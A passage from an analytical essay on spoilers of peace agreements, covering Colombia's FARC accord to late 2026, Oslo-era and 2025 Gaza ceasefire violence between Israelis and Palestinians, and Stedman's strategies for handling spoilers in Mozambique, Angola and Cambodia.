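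According to the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the likely culprits in most cases are armed groups fighting over illegal business, including FARC dissidents, the Clan del Golfo and the ELN. The same groups extort money from former fighters' cooperatives and press the former fighters to join them. A man with military experience who lives where these groups operate may decide he is safer in an armed unit.

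This makes it hard to say how much the killings caused the growth of armed groups and how much they resulted from it. Each probably contributed to the other. The state did not stop the cycle. By June 2026, a special unit of prosecutors had issued 1,552 arrest warrants over attacks on former fighters and obtained 109 convictions, only five of them against the main instigators.

### What the state delivered

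The accord gave the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame in the United States, a formal role in checking compliance. The institute tracks 578 commitments. The 2019 figures come from Colombia Peace (2020), those for the end of the seventh year from a Kroc release that IRTF Cleveland reposted, and the latest from Notre Dame's *Navigating the shift*.

| Share of commitments | November 2019 | November 2023 | November 2025 |
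|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| Well under way | 15% | 19% | about 21% |
| Minimal or not begun | 60% | 49% | nearly 43% |

Land reform is the clearest failure. By mid-June 2026 the state had delivered almost 370,000 of the promised 3 million hectares, and recipients had full legal title to only 114,000 of the hectares delivered. At the average pace since the signing, titling the rest of the 3 million would take about 240 more years. Spending on the accord is also hard to trace. Infobae's *Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) reports that the national Comptroller reviewed 136 investment projects that the government had labelled as peace spending in 2025 and found that only 18 were wholly devoted to the accord.

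The Kroc Institute thinks that this failure contributed to the rise of the armed factions. It compared the accord with other peace agreements and found that dissident groups are more likely to emerge when implementation is weak, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute identifies Colombia's next steps in fourth peace implementation report*. But the causation could run the other way, because officials cannot survey farms or build roads where armed men turn them back. Slow implementation also cannot explain why Mordisco left, since he refused to demobilise in 2016, before the state had had a chance to break its promises. It may well be why he found so many people to recruit.

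Hostile presidents do not fully explain the delays either. The magazine Cambio, as reported by Infobae, compared three periods of 19 months. Completed commitments rose by 106 under Santos, from December 2016, by 22 at the start of Duque's term, and by only 7 at the start of the term of Gustavo Petro, the left-wing president who took office in 2022 and supported the accord. Santos had the easy commitments, such as passing laws and collecting weapons. The measure also understates Petro's progress, because a promise to hand out 3 million hectares counts as incomplete until the last hectare is handed out. In the accord's ninth year, under Petro, the Kroc Institute recorded titles for 40,052 hectares, more than half of all the land titled since the signing.

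### A promise that depends on four elections

A 15-year programme that began in 2016 has to survive the presidential elections of 2018, 2022, 2026 and 2030. Colombia tried to protect it with a 2017 constitutional amendment that obliges the state to carry out the accord in good faith for three full presidential terms, until 2030. Fabio Alzate, the senior official who audits post-conflict spending, therefore calls the accord a policy of the state and not of any one government in Caracol Radio's *Contraloría tras 10 años del Acuerdo Final* (2026).

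But the duty of good faith did not require a specific level of funding, and Duque gave the accord much less money than it needed. In March 2019 he also sent parts of the law governing the Special Jurisdiction for Peace back to Congress. His objections failed, and the law was in force by the time Márquez rearmed, but for several months the former commanders could not be sure what rules the court would apply to them.

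Legal insecurity probably mattered most to people like Márquez and Santrich, who could face extradition to the United States. It explains less convincingly why an 18-year-old in Cauca who had never been in the FARC joined the EMC in 2023.

### Total Peace

Under a policy he called Total Peace, Petro tried to negotiate with nearly every armed group at once. His government opened separate talks with the ELN, the EMC, the Segunda Marquetalia and others, declared ceasefires with several of them, and discussed terms of surrender with criminal organisations such as the Clan del Golfo.

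The talks split the groups, as Duursma and Fliervoet's research would suggest. The EMC broke up in 2024, when the government suspended its ceasefire with the group in the south-west. Mordisco went back to war, while a commander called Calarcá stayed in the talks with a faction that became the Estado Mayor de Bloques y Frentes (EMBF). That year the Comuneros del Sur, an ELN unit in the department of Nariño, left the ELN to negotiate separately. The Segunda Marquetalia also split, and the faction that wanted to continue the talks without Márquez became the Coordinadora Nacional – Ejército Bolivariano (CNEB).

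In each case one faction continued to negotiate, which was partly good news for the government. But the leaders it left behind still had their guns and now had a new enemy nearby. In late May 2026, fighting between the EMC and the EMBF escalated in the department of Guaviare. Officials and UN staff recovered the remains of nearly 50 people, 11 of them children.

The worst violence came in Catatumbo, a coca-growing region on the Venezuelan border. In January 2025 the ELN attacked the 33rd Front, a dissident FARC unit allied with Calarcá. The fighting killed dozens and drove tens of thousands from their homes within weeks. Both groups had been negotiating with the government, and Petro suspended the talks with the ELN. In June 2026 the United Nations was still reporting high levels of mass displacement in the surrounding department.

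The fighting in Catatumbo showed that separate truces with the government left armed groups free to fight one another. If a government signs a truce with each of five groups, ten pairs of groups can still fight. A group could respect its truce with the army and use the break to attack a rival, recruit, and tax the local population.

The policy's critics say it therefore helped the armed groups expand, and official counts seem to support them. The military's figures show about 13,000 members in 2022 and 29,000 in 2026. A separate estimate puts the 2026 total at twice that of 2018, which would mean numbers barely changed under Duque and more than doubled under Petro. This timing also makes it less likely that the 2016 accord itself caused the growth, which appeared only six years later. But these counts may not all measure the same thing, and the officials now citing them work for a government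 that campaigned against Total Peace. Coca cultivation also grew in those years and could have contributed to the increase.

Total Peace led 99 members of the CNEB to gather in the southern department of Putumayo and disarm on 18 June 2026, seven weeks before Petro left office. They were about one in 290 of the country's armed-group members.

### The policy of the new government

Abelardo de la Espriella, who had promised an iron-fist approach, won the presidency on 21 June 2026 with 49.6% of the vote, against 48.7% for Petro's ally Iván Cepeda. He took office on 7 August and, at the end of the month, ended the talks with Calarcá's faction, the CNEB and a paramilitary group in the Sierra Nevada because he saw no "real and verifiable" will for peace, according to Independent en Español's *Presidente de Colombia pone fin a los diálogos de paz*. On 11 September he ended all the other talks,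 according to Dorado Suaza (2026), in *Colombia’s de la Espriella ends negotiations with armed groups*. Petro had already suspended the negotiations with the ELN and the EMC, according to la diaria's *El presidente colombiano De la Espriella anunció oficialmente el fin*.

Fighters who want to leave the war must now surrender individually to the courts, and the army will pursue the rest. The new government ordered the Putumayo zone, where the 99 had assembled, to close by 30 September (El Comercio's *De la Espriella desmonta la ‘paz total’ de Petro*). The 99 had given up their weapons to a government with seven weeks left in office, and its successor withdrew the arrangement within four months. Commanders will probably remember this when future Colombian presidents make them offers.

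De la Espriella has not abandoned the 2016 accord, but he calls it a botch and has cut funding for the special court by 15% and for the unit that searches for missing people by 22%. On 30 October the Security Council renewed the UN mission for a year but, at his government's request, ended its monitoring of rural reform, so the mission will no longer verify whether the state delivers the land it promised. The mission keeps its original tasks of checking on the reintegration and safety of former fighters, according to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026).

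Three months is too short to judge the military offensive. Crítica's *Colombia* (2026) reports that armed groups carried out two attacks in the 24 hours around the accord's tenth anniversary on 24 November. By September, the UN mission had recorded 15 attempted murders of former fighters in 2026, compared with five in all of 2025, but some of the 2026 attempts came before the change of government.

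### In what sense the accord survived

Nilsson's two measures give different results for Colombia. Overall peace failed, because the ELN never stopped fighting. Peace between the signatories mostly held, though strictly that depends on whether Márquez's group counts as part of the FARC. Its leader had negotiated the accord, but the organisation that signed it did not go back to war.

Former fighters have set up over 300 cooperatives since 2017. In April 2026, about 80 former fighters ran for seats on local community boards, and 27 won. Iris Marín, the ombudsman, argues that critics fault the accord for not ending every war in Colombia, which it never promised to do. She told the Associated Press that it was supposed to end the war with the FARC and did.

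She is right about the text, but many people in the countryside had been led to hope for more. The accord's rural chapters promised to change the conditions in which armed groups grow, but the state has carried out those chapters least. Researchers at the Universidad del Rosario (2025) describe the post-accord period as different in each territory. The United Nations still considers the country more peaceful overall than it was in the worst years of the conflict. Yet between late March and early June 2026, armed groups restricted the movement of at least 316,000 people in Cauca and the Amazon region.

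Both conditions can exist in one department. In Caquetá, in the south, a former guerrilla now takes birdwatchers through the hills where his unit used to camp, and tourists ride boats on a river where people once found bodies. But according to the United Nations, armed groups confined whole communities in Caquetá and other departments in the spring of 2026.

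## How did opponents on both sides damage Israeli-Palestinian agreements?

Israelis and Palestinians have never signed a final peace agreement like those in Northern Ireland and Colombia. In the Oslo accord of September 1993, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) recognised each other. Israel agreed to withdraw from Gaza and the West Bank town of Jericho, and to let an elected Palestinian council govern parts of the occupied territories for five years. The PLO, under Yasser Arafat, agreed to give up terrorism. The two sides put off the hardest questions, which they were supposed to negotiate during those five years: Jerusalem, refugees, borders and the roughly 120,000 Israeli settlers in the territories.

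Each stage needed a further agreement, which gave opponents many chances to strike. Hamas, an Islamist movement outside the PLO, and the smaller Islamic Jihad rejected any recognition of Israel. Some Israeli religious nationalists believed no government had the right to give up the land. Israel's largest opposition party, Likud, also opposed the accord but fought it in parliament and at elections.

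### From the Hebron massacre to the 1996 election

On 25 February 1994 an Israeli settler shot dead 29 Muslims at prayer in a Hebron shrine holy to both Muslims and Jews. He supported Kach, a far-right group that, according to Kydd and Walter, wanted eventually to expel the Palestinians. The PLO broke off talks for about a month. Israel banned Kach but left the Hebron settlers where they were. On 6 April, as the traditional forty days of mourning ended, a Hamas car bomb killed eight people in the Israeli town of Afula. A week later another Hamas bomber killed five in Hadera. Hamas said it was avenging the Hebron killings.

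Deadlier attacks followed. In October 1994 a Hamas bomber killed 22 people on a bus in Tel Aviv, and in January 1995 two Islamic Jihad bombers killed more than 20, nearly all of them soldiers, at a road junction near Netanya. Israel often responded to bombings by closing its borders to Palestinian workers, which cost many families their income. Many Palestinians became poorer after an agreement that was supposed to improve their lives, and Hamas could tell them that Arafat had made a bad deal.

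In October 1995 Israel's parliament voted 61 to 59 to approve a second Oslo agreement, which extended Palestinian rule to the main West Bank towns. On 4 November Yigal Amir, a Jewish law student who wanted to stop the handover of land, shot and killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin after a peace rally in Tel Aviv.

Amir attacked his own side, unlike the extremists in Kydd and Walter's model, and at first the attack did not achieve what he wanted. Rabin's successor, Shimon Peres, withdrew troops from six West Bank towns before the end of 1995 and had a wide lead in the polls. In January 1996 the Palestinians held their first general election, which Arafat won.

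In January 1996 Israeli agents killed Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker. Starting on 25 February, Palestinian bombers carried out four attacks in nine days, killing about 60 people in Jerusalem, Ashkelon and Tel Aviv. On 29 May the Likud leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, defeated Prime Minister Shimon Peres by about 29,000 votes out of some three million. Peres would have stayed in office if 15,000 of Netanyahu's voters had chosen him instead. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, points out that the bombings angered Israelis, who turned to Netanyahu, but did not force Israel out of the West Bank.

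Netanyahu slowed the implementation of the Oslo agreements but did not cancel them. Arafat's Islamist and left-wing rivals could then argue that Arafat had recognised Israel and received very little in return. Extremists on each side thus strengthened the other's arguments against the agreements without cooperating.

### Six rounds of Hamas attacks

*Sabotaging the Peace* uses the period from 1993 to 2001 to test Kydd and Walter's claim that an attack does the most damage when the target thinks the signatories could have prevented it. The paper groups Hamas's violence in those years around six events.

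| Attacks | Nearby event | What Israelis believed about Arafat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1993 | First Oslo accord | He could not stop every attack | Talks continued |
| April 1994 | Cairo agreement on Gaza and Jericho | Only 35% thought the PLO could control terrorism | Both sides signed |
| October 1994 | Israel's peace treaty with Jordan | His police were weak and his support was falling | Israel and Jordan signed |
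| February–March 1996 | Israeli election in May | He was strong, having won 88% of the vote | Peres lost and the process slowed |
| July–October 1998 | Wye agreement on further withdrawals | He was trying harder to stop attacks | Both sides signed |
| December 2000 onwards | Israeli election in February 2001 | He was in full control of the streets | Ehud Barak lost to Ariel Sharon and serious talks ended |

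At first Israelis did not expect much of Arafat. In a poll taken just before the first accord, 75% expected violence to increase, though most supported the accord. Peres often said that Israel wanted complete effort from the PLO but did not expect complete success. Arafat did not yet control the areas where Hamas operated, and he had arrested some of its members.

When Arafat won the election, turnout was highest in Gaza, where Hamas was based, which suggested that he could now move against Hamas without losing Palestinian support. When bombs went off a month later, even Israelis who wanted peace began to suspect that he was unwilling to stop Hamas rather than unable. Public support for the peace process fell more between February and May 1996 than at any other time in the period.

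Kydd and Walter also offer an explanation for the quiet periods. Before Israel's 1999 election, bombs would have turned voters against Netanyahu and helped Barak, who favoured negotiations. Once Barak was in office, bombs were unlikely to change his mind, so Hamas waited until he faced re-election.

The 1998 episode fits Kydd and Walter's model worst. Hamas carried out ten attacks between July and October, and nobody thought Arafat was weak, yet Netanyahu still signed the Wye agreement. Kydd and Walter explain this with three further factors. Support for the process had recovered from 43.9% in August 1997 to 57.3%, and voters blamed Netanyahu for the lack of progress. The agreement also let Israel withhold each withdrawal until the US Central Intelligence Agency had verified that the Palestinians had met security conditions. The model implies that an agreement should include such conditions,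 but the six cases are only a weak test of the theory if one of them needs several extra factors to explain it.

Both successful rounds came shortly before an election that a hard-line challenger could win, so we cannot tell from the six cases whether Arafat's reputation for strength mattered more than the timing of the elections. The 1996 election was so close that the bombs may have decided it, but so may almost anything else that moved a few thousand votes.

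Some of the details are also doubtful. Kydd and Walter say the April 1994 attacks failed partly because Hamas aimed them at settlers in the territories, but the attacks took place in Afula and Hadera, which are both inside Israel. They say Hamas stopped all attacks after July 1995, but a Hamas bomber struck a Jerusalem bus that August. Their figure of 102 deaths in February and March 1996 is far above the usual count.

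Revenge explains the timing of two rounds of bombings about as well as strategy does. The April 1994 bombings came 40 days after the Hebron massacre, and the 1996 bombings came seven weeks after Israel killed Ayyash. Kydd and Walter reply that, in event data from 1991 to 1995, Palestinians did not respond in kind to Israeli actions. But those data treat the PLO and Hamas as one actor and end before Ayyash's death.

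Kydd and Walter developed their model with this conflict in mind and already knew how each round had ended. They also chose which polls and events to count as signs of Arafat's strength. The case shows that their mechanism could have worked as they describe, but it does little to confirm the model. A fairer test would use conflicts they had not studied. The closest to an independent check on the same period is Bueno de Mesquita's monthly count of deaths, which showed no clear spike.

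### Rivalry among the Palestinians

Kydd and Walter assume that Hamas was trying to influence Israelis. In *Spoiling Inside and Out* (2009), the political scientist Wendy Pearlman argues that the Palestinian factions were just as concerned with one another. A peace process brings the faction that negotiates foreign recognition, money and institutional power over its rivals. This gives the rivals a reason to attack the process regardless of where the border would run.

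Kydd and Walter's idea of outbidding explains part of this, but Pearlman extends the argument to those who make peace. Leaders may enter negotiations partly because being invited confirms that they speak for the nation. She expects such motives to matter most in movements with no accepted way to decide who represents them. The dominant faction usually has the most to gain from talks, and the weaker factions have the most to lose.

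Pearlman's first case predates Oslo by twenty years. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States and the Soviet Union called a peace conference in Geneva. The PLO was then a coalition whose member groups had their own strategies and often their own foreign backers. In June 1974 its largest faction, Arafat's Fatah, persuaded the PLO's parliament to accept a Palestinian authority on any land that Israel left, a large step towards a two-state solution. Other observers thought the war had convinced the PLO that it could not win by force. Pearlman puts more weight on the PLO's competition with Jordan, which also claimed to represent the Palestinians. Smaller factions carried out attacks to undermine the diplomacy. But the first group to endorse an interim settlement was a small Marxist faction, so weakness does not always turn a group into a spoiler.

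Pearlman suggests that an opposition faction may hold back when its own public is hopeful about peace, even if it still rejects the agreement. This offers a different explanation for the lull that began in late 1994. Middle East Forum's *Who Will Succeed Yasir Arafat* says that Hamas retreated from terrorism in 1994–95 because its violence seemed to be slowing Israel's withdrawal from West Bank towns, and it did not want Palestinians to blame it. By February 1996 most of that withdrawal was complete, so Hamas had less to lose by resuming attacks. Kydd and Walter's explanation, that Arafat had just become strong enough for Israelis to blame, fits the same dates. The timing of the attacks therefore cannot show which consideration mattered more, though records of Hamas's deliberations might.

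Arafat had rivals inside Fatah too. According to Usher's *Facing Defeat*, Arafat used the leaders of the *tanzim*, Fatah's local organisation, both to contain Palestinian opposition to Oslo and at times to strengthen his negotiating position. If so, Kydd and Walter's model is too simple when it has the target of attacks judge whether he was trustworthy or untrustworthy, because he may have wanted the agreement to survive and still found some violence useful.

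*Missing the Spoiler*, a study of Israel's policy towards Hamas in those years, finds that the Israeli negotiators assumed the PLO would deal with Hamas because doing so was clearly in its interest, and never discussed the matter in detail. They apparently lacked the foresight that Nilsson expects of signatories. Three-quarters of ordinary Israelis expected more violence, and they may have been more realistic than the people who wrote the accord.

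### Would Oslo have failed without spoilers?

Critics disagree about why the Oslo accords failed. One argument is that neither side kept its promises. The accords left the settlements to the final negotiations and did not expressly ban new building in the meantime. By 2000 the number of settlers in the West Bank and Gaza had grown to about 200,000, not counting East Jerusalem. Palestinians saw Israel taking land it was supposed to be negotiating over. Israelis complained that Arafat released Hamas prisoners and did not collect illegal weapons. The five-year interim period ended in May 1999 with no final agreement.

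Others think the two sides wanted incompatible things. *Why the Oslo Process Doomed Peace* (2016), in the Middle East Quarterly, calls the accords Israel's "starkest strategic blunder" because they established a terrorist entity on its doorstep. On this view, there was never a sound agreement for Hamas to wreck. *Conflicted Are the Peacemakers* puts much of the blame on the moderates of both peoples, whose doubts that peace was possible led them to sabotage their own process, though its author began the project believing that extremists were solely responsible.

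The best evidence for these critics is the Camp David summit of July 2000. It failed even though, by Kydd and Walter's own account, there had been little terrorism since October 1998, and Israelis had elected Barak on a promise to seek a deal. In December, after a Palestinian uprising had begun, President Bill Clinton proposed terms of his own. In a passage that opens The Washington Institute's *Spoilers* (2009), the American diplomat Martin Indyk writes that Arafat reneged at the last moment. Palestinian negotiators dispute this. They said at the time that the proposals were too vague and required Palestinians to give up too much on refugees and Jerusalem.

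Spoilers may already have harmed the process, even though the summit failed during a quiet period. By then the process had spent three years under a prime minister who opposed it and who might not have won without the bombings of 1996. Spoiling and broken promises also made each other worse. After an attack, Israel would delay a withdrawal. Arafat lost support because of the delay, which made it riskier for him to arrest Hamas members. According to a report for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), assumptions on both sides led extremists to drive out moderates, and even strong and wise leaders might have felt compelled to make many of the same mistakes.

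Spoilers plausibly decided the 1996 election, but the case that they caused Oslo's final collapse is much weaker. Nobody can say whether Rabin, or Peres with a full term, would have reached an agreement on Jerusalem and the refugees.

### Opponents who used votes and courts

Israeli voters, not Hamas, had the power to remove Peres from office. In *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace* (2015), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, Miriam Fendius Elman studies opponents who work through institutions. She uses "spoiler" for any dissatisfied group, violent or not, that tries to foil an agreement preferred by the government and a majority of the public. She argues that in a democracy, groups that cannot use force may turn to political institutions, legal mechanisms or the media.

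Elman thinks these opponents are especially hard for democratic governments to manage, because such governments have a limited ability to suppress views that reject peace and cannot fully control the media or the schools. Coercion also has drawbacks. But a democracy's culture of peaceful argument makes it harder for opponents to use violence. In *Spoiling and Coping with Spoilers*, Galia Golan and Gilead Sher add some less obvious potential spoilers, including negotiators and the courts.

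These opponents are not spoilers in Stedman's sense, because an armed faction overrides everyone else's decision about an agreement, while a party that wins an election by opposing it takes part in that decision. Elman's definition requires that a majority favour the agreement, which was often in doubt. The second Oslo agreement passed by two votes. By August 1997, 43.9% of Israelis supported the process and their government did not, so it is hard to say that anyone in Israel was spoiling Oslo then under her definition.

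Opposition can also stop an agreement before anyone drafts it. Mitvim's *Spoilers of Peace and the Dilemmas of Conflict Resolution* (2012) looks at the large parts of the Israeli and Palestinian mainstream that had lost hope in peace. Its main example is the idea that Israel has "no Palestinian partner", which Barak launched as political spin after Camp David. *The Opposition Within*, a 2013 article by Jaraba and Ben Shitrit, similarly describes how domestic pressure constrained both Netanyahu and the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas. Both leaders had reason to fear the consequences of making concessions, even without violence.

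### The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025

Hamas, the main outside spoiler of the 1990s, was the Palestinian signatory to the next large agreement. It had taken control of Gaza in 2007, and on 7 October 2023 it attacked Israel and killed about 1,200 people. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead in the war that followed. The agreement, a ceasefire brokered by US President Donald Trump, took effect on 10 October 2025.

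Israel pulled back to a "Yellow Line" that left it in control of about 53% of Gaza. Trump's 20-point plan then called for Hamas to disarm, for Israel to withdraw further, and for a committee of Palestinian technocrats to run the territory with help from an International Stabilization Force. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan in November 2025.

The first stage has survived in the sense that full-scale war has not resumed. But by the end of November 2026, more than 1,600 Palestinians, almost four a day, and five Israeli soldiers had died in Gaza, according to Reuters figures in Khaama Press' *Israel Approves International Force Deployment*. Under Nilsson's rule of 25 deaths in a calendar year, the peace between the signatories would almost certainly count as failed in 2026.

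Each side says the other has broken the agreement. Hamas cites Israel's strikes, its limits on aid, and its refusal to let the Palestinian committee into Gaza. Israel says Hamas is rebuilding its forces and planning attacks on Israeli soldiers and civilians. Israel has also moved the Yellow Line and now holds about 70% of Gaza, as The Times of Israel's *IDF says Khan Younis strike killed senior commander in Hamas aerial force* (2026) reports.

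### Who disarms first

On 30 July 2026, after months of talks, Hamas accepted a 15-point plan for handing over its weapons to the Palestinian committee, starting with police weapons and ending with personal arms. *Trump announces Gaza breakthrough*, by Jaramillo, Diamond and Shalev, reports that Hamas negotiator Ghazi Hamad called the agreement a package and told CNN that Hamas would take no step on weapons until Israel stopped its attacks and targeted killings, returned to the Yellow Line and let in much more aid.

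Israel has not accepted the plan. JNS's *Board of Peace, Mladenov hail ‘historic’ agreement on Hamas disarmament* quotes an Israeli source saying that Israel would not leave the Yellow Line until disarmament was complete. Defence Minister Israel Katz repeated this on 1 December and added that the Israeli army would most likely have to disarm Hamas itself.

This is a commitment problem. If Hamas disarmed first, it could not make Israel withdraw, and if Israel withdrew first, it would lose its main means of making Hamas disarm. The plan tries to solve this by exchanging weapons for territory in stages, so that neither side has to risk everything at once. A US official told CNN that "this isn't really a trust deal". But staging cannot help until one side takes the first step, and the two sides disagree about whose turn it is.

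Hamas may also be unable to make other groups disarm. Trump announced that the deal covered all the armed groups in Gaza, but within hours Islamic Jihad, which was a party to the original ceasefire, called reports of the agreement "inaccurate". In November, though, a Hamas spokesman said the Palestinian factions had accepted the plan. According to The American Conservative's *The Board of Peace’s New Gaza Deal Faces Major Hurdles*, Israel backs some armed militias in Gaza, and Hamas wants them dismantled before it gives up its heavy weapons. On this account, Israel is demanding full disarmament while supporting some of the gunmen.

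### Opponents inside the Israeli government

Two far-right ministers have opposed the plan from within the cabinet. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich called for a new vote on Israel's part in it, and National Security Minister Itamar Ben-Gvir said the July agreement was unacceptable. Ben-Gvir, who now has a vote on whether foreign troops may enter Gaza, was as a teenager an activist in Kach, the movement Israel banned after the Hebron massacre.

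The ministers' pressure seems to have worked for a while. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* reports that the security cabinet approved a small deployment in July 2026 but Netanyahu put it on hold because of the ministers. Israel's election on 27 October produced no clear winner, and on 29 November the caretaker government approved a pilot mission. Ben-Gvir reportedly voted against it.

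The approval is narrower than what the Security Council authorised. Israel says the force's only task will be to disarm Hamas, while the UN mandate also includes protecting civilians and training Palestinian police. Kobi Michael, a researcher at INSS, said he knew of no country willing to fight Hamas to disarm it. Troops could arrive as early as January 2027, but nobody has said what they will do if Hamas or another group refuses to give up its weapons.

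### A monitor with little power to enforce

The Board of Peace, a new international body headed by Trump, oversees the ceasefire. More than two dozen countries joined as founding members, including Israel. Palestinians objected that the Board had invited none of their representatives, according to KIRO 7's *A high-stakes test for Trump’s Gaza ceasefire board as Hamas disarmament looms*. Given its membership, the Board might be expected to side with Israel, and it seemed to in May 2026, when its envoy, the Bulgarian diplomat Nickolay Mladenov, wrote that commitments under the ceasefire would be void if Hamas did not accept the disarmament framework within a reasonable time.

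Since Hamas accepted the roadmap, the Board has criticised both parties. Its second report to the Security Council, in November, said that Hamas's military activity continued and that neither party had fully kept the promise to stop fighting. It added that each day of Israeli strikes "delays putting Hamas's agreement to the roadmap to the test", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*. Hamas may well have signed as a tactic, as Israeli officials believe. But as long as Israel keeps striking and will not start the plan, Hamas has a reason not to disarm even if it signed sincerely. Observers can therefore learn little about its intentions from its conduct.

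The Board of Peace can determine who has broken the agreement but has few ways to make anyone comply. The Times of Israel's *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council* reports that the Board largely avoided confronting Netanyahu during the election campaign because it expected him to defy it. On 24 November Mladenov reportedly warned him that the Board would hand back its mandate if Israel did not meet its commitments. Five days later the cabinet approved the force, though American pressure had been building for months and the warning may have had little to do with the decision.

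### Why no single attack has ended the ceasefire

On 19 October 2025, nine days into the ceasefire, gunmen killed two Israeli soldiers in Rafah, in the Israeli-held part of Gaza. Hamas's armed wing said it had lost contact with its fighters there months earlier and was not responsible. Israel blamed Hamas and carried out strikes that Palestinian health officials said killed dozens of people, then announced that it was enforcing the ceasefire again. The agreement survived, although no independent investigator established who had ordered the attack.

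One reason is that the agreement lets Israel respond to attacks without leaving it. A clause allows Israel to act against people who threaten its troops or are preparing an attack. The Times of Israel reports that the army uses this clause to justify hunting down senior commanders and those who took part in the October 2023 attack. *Israel kills senior Hamas commander in Gaza* (Liebermann and Dahman, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the army killed a senior Hamas commander, two months after killing his predecessor. On 1 December it killed at least three more Hamas members, including the deputy head of the group's aerial force. Because Israel can punish an attack and stay in the agreement, an attack does not force it to decide whether it trusts Hamas.

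Hamas does not have that option, and it has not treated the death of a commander as the end of the agreement. Its behaviour suggests it has probably concluded that a return to full war would harm it more. On 30 November its spokesman repeated that it was committed to the ceasefire and the disarmament plan, according to DeCamp's *Hamas Says It’s Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal* (2026). Around the same time, its leader Khalil al-Hayya said it remained committed to jihad to liberate Palestinian land. Mediators can quote the spokesman, but al-Hayya's statement gives Israelis a reason to doubt Hamas's sincerity.

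The ceasefire has also required little of either side since the opening exchange of hostages for prisoners. Both have kept their weapons, so neither has to rely on the other's promises as Israel relied on Arafat's in 1996. Bombs do less damage to such an agreement because there is less trust to destroy. The steps that would require trust have not happened. The Board warned in its report that "a ceasefire that delivers nothing visible cannot be sustained indefinitely", and more than a year after the fighting was supposed to stop, much of Gaza's population of about two million is facing another winter in tents.

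## What has kept spoilers in check?

Like the Board of Peace in Gaza, the United Nations struggled to enforce the peace agreements it oversaw in the 1990s, often because it was short of troops or money. Stedman compared how the custodians of such agreements handled five spoilers in four countries. He judged each case by whether the spoiler ended up weaker or stronger relative to its opponents, and counted two of the five as successes.

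He groups the custodians' actions into three strategies. Inducement means giving the spoiler what it wants. A spoiler may say that it is afraid and ask for protection, that the terms are unfair and ask for a larger share, or that its cause is just and ask for recognition. Socialization means setting rules of acceptable behaviour and judging the spoiler's demands and conduct by them. The custodian rewards compliance, punishes breaches, and keeps making the case for the rules to the leaders and the public.

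The third strategy, coercion, covers threats, punishment and efforts to reduce the damage a spoiler can do. Custodians seldom used force against spoilers, though NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995, and peacekeepers in Somalia and Sri Lanka pursued the leaders of armed groups without catching them. Two milder variants were more common. In what Stedman calls the "departing-train" strategy, the custodian goes ahead without the spoiler, which can join later but cannot hold up the process. In the withdrawal strategy, the custodian threatens to end its support and remove its peacekeepers.

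Stedman recommends inducement for limited spoilers and socialization for greedy ones. For total spoilers, he recommends either military defeat or a "departing train" strategy, in which the peace process goes ahead whether or not they join.

### Mozambique: money and recognition for RENAMO

RENAMO signed a peace agreement with Mozambique's government in October 1992, just as Angola's agreement was collapsing. The UN doubted that RENAMO meant to comply. South Africa had trained and supplied the movement, which had killed civilians indiscriminately and forced children to fight. UN peacekeepers arrived late, which gave both sides an excuse to stall, and RENAMO then boycotted the process for three months.

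The UN's special representative, Aldo Ajello, combined inducement with socialization by offering RENAMO money and respectability. Italy gave him $15 million to help turn the movement into a political party, and he could release the money in stages as RENAMO complied. Its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, also wanted to be seen as a nationalist who had fought for democracy, not as South Africa's puppet. Despite their distaste, the leaders of neighbouring countries received him as a national figure, while making clear that his new standing depended on keeping the peace.

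Dhlakama found that complaints brought rewards, so he made more of them. Ajello granted several demands that went beyond the agreement before he lost patience. In October 1993 he used a visit by the UN secretary-general to warn RENAMO that the process would continue only if it met its obligations, and RENAMO began to cooperate again. But the UN's threat to leave became less believable as the election of October 1994 approached. The UN had spent $800 million on the peace process, and nobody thought it would withdraw before the vote.

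When Dhlakama tried to boycott the election at the last moment, diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa told him they would not accept any obstruction. The UN and the United States then promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO returned, lost, and took its seats in parliament. Stedman concludes that inducement works only with a limited spoiler and needs a credible threat to show where the concessions end. In Mozambique the neighbours had to make that threat because the UN had never set a limit.

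### Angola: concessions to the stronger army

UNITA and the Angolan government both expected to win the election of September 1992, so both refused to include power-sharing in their agreement, which left the loser with no ministries or provincial governorships. Disarmament also went badly. By May 1992 about 70% of an estimated 160,000 soldiers had reported to assembly points, but only 6,000 had demobilised. More government soldiers than UNITA soldiers demobilised over the summer, and desertion and drunkenness were widespread among the government soldiers who remained, while UNITA's army kept its discipline. In August UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, told officials in Washington that a surprise attack could take the country.

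Savimbi won 40% of the presidential vote to President Eduardo dos Santos's 49.5%, which meant a runoff. International observers found no fraud, but Savimbi alleged it and sent his army to seize territory. The United States, his patron for years, treated his behaviour as understandable and pressed the party that had won the parliamentary election to share power with him. American diplomats in Angola had recommended an ultimatum backed by the threat of force.

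In Stedman's judgment, the offer convinced Savimbi that outside powers would tolerate a return to war. Savimbi did not depend on anything the mediators could withhold, because he had income from diamond mines and supporters in Zaire and the South African armed forces who would keep supplying him. By the time he came back to negotiations in November 1993, 300,000 Angolans had died. He returned after the government had rearmed and driven his forces back, the UN had imposed sanctions, and the United States had recognised the government.

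### Cambodia: an election without the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge signed the Paris Peace Accords in October 1991 under pressure from its foreign sponsors, but refused to disarm in June 1992. It demanded that the UN dismantle the administration of the existing government, the State of Cambodia, and it read a clause about removing "foreign forces" as an order to expel ethnic Vietnamese civilians. The UN's representative, Yasushi Akashi, concluded that meeting the first demand would produce chaos and meeting the second would violate human rights.

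The deputy commander of the UN force wanted a show of strength. Akashi and the commander, General John Sanderson, refused, partly because they thought the countries that had sent troops would not support a war. They decided instead to hold the election in May 1993 as planned, with or without the Khmer Rouge. Sanderson moved his peacekeepers to protect the vote and had soldiers from the other factions help them. The UN also set up a radio station to counter Khmer Rouge propaganda.

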